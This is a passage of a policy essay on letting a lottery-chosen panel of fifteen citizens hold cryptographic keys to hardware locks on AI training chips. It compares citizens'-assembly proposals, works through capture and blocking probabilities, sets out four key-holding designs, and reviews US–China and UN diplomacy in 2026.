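| A contract with an AI company | That company | The company, when the contract expires |
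| A national law | Companies and data centres in that country | The country's legislature |
| A treaty | The states that join | Any member, for itself, by withdrawing |
| A binding UN Security Council resolution | All UN members | Any of the five permanent members, by veto |

The United States and China are both permanent members of the Security Council. In every row, someone the panel is meant to restrain must first consent to it, and in the first three rows they can later withdraw that consent. The hardware could make withdrawal slower and more visible than it is under an ordinary agreement, but the panel would still need their consent.

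A company would also want reasons for a refusal and somewhere to appeal. But a judge who could overrule the keyholders and unlock the chips would in effect hold a master key, and a government could unlock them by controlling only that judge. It would be safer if a court could order the panel to reconsider, or cancel a decision that broke the panel's own rules, but could not unlock the chips itself.

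Another option is to let the company appeal to a second panel of fifteen, drawn separately. This would make it harder to obstruct a job but easier to get one improperly approved. In a draw without country limits, the Chinese and Indian governments together could block a job 47% of the time, as calculated earlier. With an appeal, they would need a blocking minority on both panels, which would happen 22% of the time. But their chance of having enough seats to approve a job would rise from 1.5% to about 3%, because winning either panel would be enough.

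### What advocates of a global body want

The main argument for involving the public is that AI will affect almost everyone, but a few companies and governments make the decisions. Landemore and colleagues made this argument in June 2023, after witnesses told the US Congress to create an AI regulator but didn't mention ordinary people. They proposed a global assembly that would agree on limits for AI and a universal bill of rights, while local assemblies wrote more specific policies. The UN would commission the process, and other groups, including leaders in AI, would design it.

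A year later, *Global Citizen Deliberation on Artificial Intelligence* set out options for involving affected people in decisions about AI, based on interviews and workshops. Tim Davies, who wrote it, works with the campaign group Connected by Data and is not the Davies who runs IANA. *Could a Global Citizens’ Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* (Patel and Wilson, 2025) lists four next steps from that work. The first is "institutional docking", which means formally connecting an assembly to a body that makes decisions.

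Patel and Wilson argue that a global body is necessary because national regulation mostly responds to harm after it happens, and because the organisations shaping AI operate across borders. Both help to run the Global Citizens' Assembly, so they are also arguing for their own project. They expected it to start discussing AI in early 2026, but the assembly that met that winter discussed food, and there seems to have been no session on AI since.

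In July 2026, the same circle of organisations proposed a permanent "citizens' track" at the UN, publishing the proposal for the opening of the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, by Tim Davies and three co-authors, asks officials to create points at which they would "hear, consider and engage with" evidence from public deliberations around the world. The University of Sheffield's *Putting People In The Lead of AI Governance at the UN* (2026) describes the accompanying casebook, which covers more than 80 participatory projects on AI with over 200,000 participants from more than 95 countries. These numbers show that people can be persuaded to take part, but they are little evidence of whether a company or government would obey the participants.

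Landemore published a more ambitious plan in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* in August 2026. AI models would first consult hundreds of millions of their users and draft a statement of what people want AI to do and never do. A large online deliberation would then revise the draft. If time allowed, citizens' assemblies around the world would feed into a final global assembly, which could ratify, amend or replace the draft. Landemore compares the resulting "constitution" to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. No court could enforce it, but governments that ignored it would damage their reputations.

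The first stage relies on the companies whose products the constitution would limit. DemocracyNext's *Public deliberation can’t be an afterthought in AI governance* asks whether a process commissioned by the organisation it is meant to govern can provide genuine democratic oversight. Landemore would address this by having the UN convene the final assembly, so that the companies do not own the process. She also admits that AI models may distort what people tell them, citing an investigation by *The Economist* that found some models more secular or more individualist than any society in a survey of 88 countries.

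Vergne's proposal comes closer to a keyholder panel. Several juries chosen by lottery would oversee advanced AI, each with its own subject, including one for safety. A "meta-jury" would settle conflicts between them. Vergne says random selection "shields against capture" but does not discuss what a government could do to jurors after the draw or specify the juries' legal powers.

He wants an open ledger to record every hearing, vote and expert briefing. This would suit an ordinary jury of experts or officials, because the public should be able to judge them by their votes. But it would endanger a keyholder under pressure, because the police could check whether the keyholder had obeyed. Some cryptographic schemes can prove that ten of fifteen people signed without revealing which ten, so the panel could publish its reasons and totals but keep individual votes secret. The secret police could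 then no longer check how a keyholder voted, unless they watched the keyholder vote, but voters and journalists would also lose a way to hold keyholders to account.

One Project's *How to Make AI Serve the Public* proposes the most powerful panel. Its Global AI Assembly (GAIA) would use assemblies chosen by lottery to set binding goals and "red lines", or absolute limits, for AI. Technical experts would turn these into standards, and existing governments would enforce them, partly by controlling access to advanced chips. *Harnessing AI*, a 2024 proposal for a treaty organisation, would fill only 5% of the seats in the organisation's assembly by lottery, and another 20% by direct election.

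| Proposal | What the citizens would do | Force of their decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Landemore and colleagues | Agree on limits and a bill of rights | Guidance for AI's development |
| Tim Davies and co-authors | Send their conclusions to UN bodies | Officials hear and consider them |
| Landemore | Approve or amend a constitution for AI | Moral and diplomatic pressure |
| Vergne | Oversee advanced AI as jurors | Not specified |
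| One Project | Set goals and absolute limits | Binding, enforced by governments |

None of these plans gives citizens cryptographic keys. One Project's plan rules out a similar role, since its assembly would set the framework but not approve individual classified operations. The engineers who design compute locks and the campaigners who design citizens' assemblies have so far worked almost separately, so a keyholder lottery would draw on both groups' work without the endorsement of either.

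### Would local assemblies do better?

Verhulst and Chwalisz object that a global assembly has no public authority "with teeth" to carry out its conclusions. They also think global discussions produce recommendations too broad to use. Local people know how a hospital or school near them uses AI, can see what happens to their advice, and can more easily trust a process close to home. By their count, one database lists 153 examples of local AI governance.

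They are probably right about hospitals and schools, but a local assembly in Nairobi or Lyon has no influence over a training run in Texas, even if the resulting model is later used to attack computers in both cities. The complaint about vague recommendations also does not apply to keyholders, who would have to answer yes or no to a particular request.

A hardware lock would also give the panel some of the enforcement power it lacks, but only for as long as states allowed the lock to work. Verhulst and Chwalisz want several layers of governance, both local and global, and their dispute with Patel and Wilson is largely about what to fund next. A town could hold its own assembly on whether to accept a data centre, while a global panel dealt with the largest training runs inside it.

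### Are citizens the right people to judge a training run?

Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, argues that citizens' assemblies are good at deciding what a society values and how much risk it will accept, and at reviewing afterwards whether an institution behaved properly. They are badly suited to diagnosing a technical incident, which needs specialists, speed and sometimes secret information. In an emergency, Xiyue would have officials act within limits an assembly had set beforehand.

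Approving a training run requires both a value judgment and a technical one. A panel might have to decide whether society should accept a one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious accident in return for better medicines. That decision depends on a technical estimate, since the real chance could be one in ten. Even a panel that judges the values well could approve a run that ends in disaster if somebody misled it about the risk.

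One reply is to divide the work. A large assembly, with months to deliberate, would set the limits. Independent assessors would check whether a job stayed within them, and keyholders would sign only if at least two teams of assessors from different countries agreed that the job was within the limits. The keyholders would mostly make sure the procedure was followed, much as the officers at ICANN's ceremonies do. Their job would be easier, but the assessors would hold much of the power, and a government could try to capture the assessors instead.

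Alternatively, keyholders could sign changes to the rules built into the chips instead of individual jobs. Rules change much less often than jobs arrive, so there would be time for careful translation and several meetings. Neither a company nor a government could raise its own computing limit without ten signatures. But any job under the limit would go ahead, including one with a harmful purpose. Founders who mainly fear a sudden jump in the size of training runs might accept that, but those who fear a coup would not, because a leader might be able to stage one with a model that the rules already permit.

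### A panel without a public

A national jury belongs to a public that shares courts, newspapers and a parliament. If juries behave badly, voters can elect someone who will change the jury system. There is no world electorate that could change a global panel this way. Critics of the European Union have long made a similar complaint, that Europe has no single people to whom its institutions could answer, and a global panel would lack even the EU's elected parliament.

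People who support global assemblies also have doubts. In 2026, Connected by Data helped host an online workshop for more than fifty people working on the citizens' track. Some participants disliked the word "citizen" because it can exclude immigrants and refugees. Others distrusted the UN, and mentioned reports that organisers had censored critical speeches at its AI for Good events. The first complaint is fairly easy to meet, because a location lottery selects people by where they live. A refugee or stateless person could hold a key like anyone else, provided the founders did not add a citizenship rule.

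Landemore gives two replies to the larger objection. The first is that men who excluded women wrote most early democratic constitutions, and later generations corrected the exclusion without discarding the constitutions. This is a good reason to begin with an imperfect process, but it applies better to a written constitution than to a panel of fifteen. People can amend a text over decades, but they cannot undo a training run that the wrong panel approved.

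Her second reply is that if nobody builds a global process, a handful of companies and a couple of governments will go on deciding for everyone else, and the world's public didn't choose them either. This seems right, and it is a problem for anyone who calls a panel illegitimate while accepting the present arrangement. But it shows only that both lack a mandate. A person in Lagos never consented to OpenAI's decisions, and being eligible for a lottery would not amount to consenting to the decisions of the fifteen strangers it selects.

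A defender might add that keyholders need less authority than lawmakers do, because they can only approve or refuse requests. This is partly right, since a panel that could tax people or write criminal laws would need far more justification. But the power to refuse is still considerable when it could block a cure or a country's defence. The most realistic source of authority is therefore the consent of states, despite its faults, and the lottery would have to be added to that.

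### Four ways to hold the keys

The keys could be held in at least four ways. A country could draw all fifteen keyholders from its own population. An international body could draw them from the whole world, with at most two per country, and require signatures from at least seven countries. A quorum of states could hold the keys, an option the flexHEG designers considered. Or the chips could have a double lock that opens only when both a quorum of states and ten of fifteen citizens have signed.

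| Design | Forcing an approval | Blocking a job | Who answers for mistakes | Likely acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National lottery | One government | The same government | National courts and voters | Good at home, poor abroad |
| Global lottery | At least seven governments | Usually three or more | The panel's treaty body | Poor among major powers |
| Quorum of states | Enough members to reach the threshold | One member, if it has a veto | Each government, at home | Best of the four |
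| Double lock | Both of the groups | Either group | Both, and each can blame the other | Possible if states want a quorum anyway |

The governments in the second row have to coerce people, and may fail, while those in the third only have to instruct their own representatives. A quorum of states is therefore easier to misuse when enough governments want the same thing. But it is also much easier to run, because it has professional staff and secure communications, and nobody has to explain the file to laypeople through interpreters.

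Accountability is uneven in all four. A quorum of states seems the most accountable, since voters can remove a government that approves something disastrous. But most of the world's people live in autocracies, where voters can do this only with difficulty or not at all. A global panel could remove a corrupt keyholder under its own rules, and it could publish its reasons, but voters could not remove the panel.

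The double lock gives the best protection against misuse, though less than it first appears to. If the states wrongly approved a dangerous run 5% of the time and the citizens 2% of the time, and their mistakes were unrelated, both would approve it only once in a thousand cases. But their mistakes would be related, because a government that wanted the run would vote for it and also pressure its own citizen keyholder. If the citizens gave in on a fifth of the occasions when the states were wrong, the overall risk would be 1%, which is ten times the simple estimate but a fifth of the risk from the states alone.

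The double lock would, however, block more good requests than either group would alone. If the states refused 10% of good requests and the citizens 5%, and the two groups' refusals were unrelated, the double lock would block about 14.5%. Companies would dislike this, and so would any government whose companies were in the lead.

The founders could let states override the citizens by unanimous vote after a delay of, say, 60 days. The British House of Lords has a similar power, since it can delay most bills for about a year but not stop them. Citizens could then force a public argument without having the last word. A government that waited out the 60 days would still need every other state in the quorum to agree, including its rivals. This version seems the most likely to win acceptance while still giving the citizens' keys some effect.

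### What governments agreed to in November 2026

Governments discussed AI safety unusually often in the autumn of 2026, but none of their agreements comes close to a shared lock. On 9 November, six countries (France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain) and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*). The companies promised shutdown mechanisms and outside testing, but the signatories set no common limits on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA said the declaration was too weak.

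The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) states that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone, which is a reason to share control. But its first commitment is to a common framework for evaluating models and managing their risks, which would leave each company in charge of its own machines. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, though the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the discussion.

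Two weeks later, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop, within a year, a multilateral framework with credible and independent oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said participants wanted an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) adds that countries could begin by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight.

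The next day Guterres told the Security Council that AI companies should be as accountable as the makers of aircraft, medicines and nuclear technology, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He did not propose choosing people by lottery, though "independent oversight" could in principle include people chosen that way. His term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will be in office for most of the year he asked for.

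### Why would Washington or Beijing agree?

The United States has the most to lose from a global panel. Many of the runs that the panel would judge belong to American companies, yet about half of all draws would include nobody from the United States. Hegseth, a senior official, was angry at Anthropic when the American company merely appeared to hold a veto. A panel of fifteen mostly foreign citizens would presumably get a worse reception. Trump gathered leading AI executives in September to sign an agreement, but it relied mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026).

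The American public may be more receptive. One Project cites a poll in which 66% of Americans supported citizen panels that help set AI rules, with similar support among Trump and Biden voters. But support would probably fall if the panel could stop an American company, not just help set rules, and most of its members lived abroad.

China has a different reason for suspicion, because the lock would be on chips that American firms designed, and the US government might secretly order a way around it. Recent American policy has not made that fear easier to dismiss. In mid-November the United States and eight partners agreed to protect AI supply chains from risks involving China, according to EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026). The US government also tightened chip export limits just before Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on 19 November, according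 to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

Yet the two presidents agreed at that meeting to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI. Bessent said afterwards that they also wanted humans involved in all military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). In September their governments had arranged a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", due to meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026)). They had also agreed on a channel for handling AI incidents (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026)). So both governments see some dangers that neither can deal with alone, and they prefer to discuss them directly with each other.

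The best reason for either superpower to accept a lock is that the other would be locked too. *Harnessing AI* proposes that either superpower could join its planned organisation at any time, but that its membership would stay suspended until the other had joined, so neither would have to bind itself first.

Suspended membership removes the obstacle if both governments would rather have a mutual limit than a race and hold back only for fear of being limited alone. But the leading country can stay out if it would rather keep its lead. Each government would also need a way to check that the other had no unlocked chips.

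A lottery might help slightly with distrust between the United States and China. Neither would let an official from the other hold a decisive key. Both could find it easier to tolerate fifteen people whom neither government appointed, particularly with a limit of two per country. But each would worry that the other could influence the draw, and a major power used to bargaining for vetoes may not want a panel it cannot instruct.

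Outside pressure could also lead countries to accept a panel. Landemore thinks countries that refuse her proposed process would lose diplomatic credibility and access to joint safety research and favourable chip supplies. This could persuade many middle-sized countries, but it is a much weaker threat to the United States, which has more influence over chip supplies than anyone else, and to China, which is already under American export controls.

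One Project would go ahead without China, relying on the democracies that control the chip supply chain. Their governments could require a lock on every advanced chip they export, and buyers would have little choice at first. But China would have good reason to see the lock as another export control, and would try harder to make chips without one. Excluding the Chinese government while keeping 18% of the lottery's points in China would also be odd. That government could obstruct recruitment there and punish anyone who served.

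A company could begin without a treaty. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the Paris Call, and either could agree by contract that its software would not resume a halted training run until ten of fifteen citizens had signed. The company could end the arrangement whenever the contract allowed, and its government could order it to. A one-year trial would still provide the first evidence of how often citizens refuse, how long they take, and whether any government tries to contact them.
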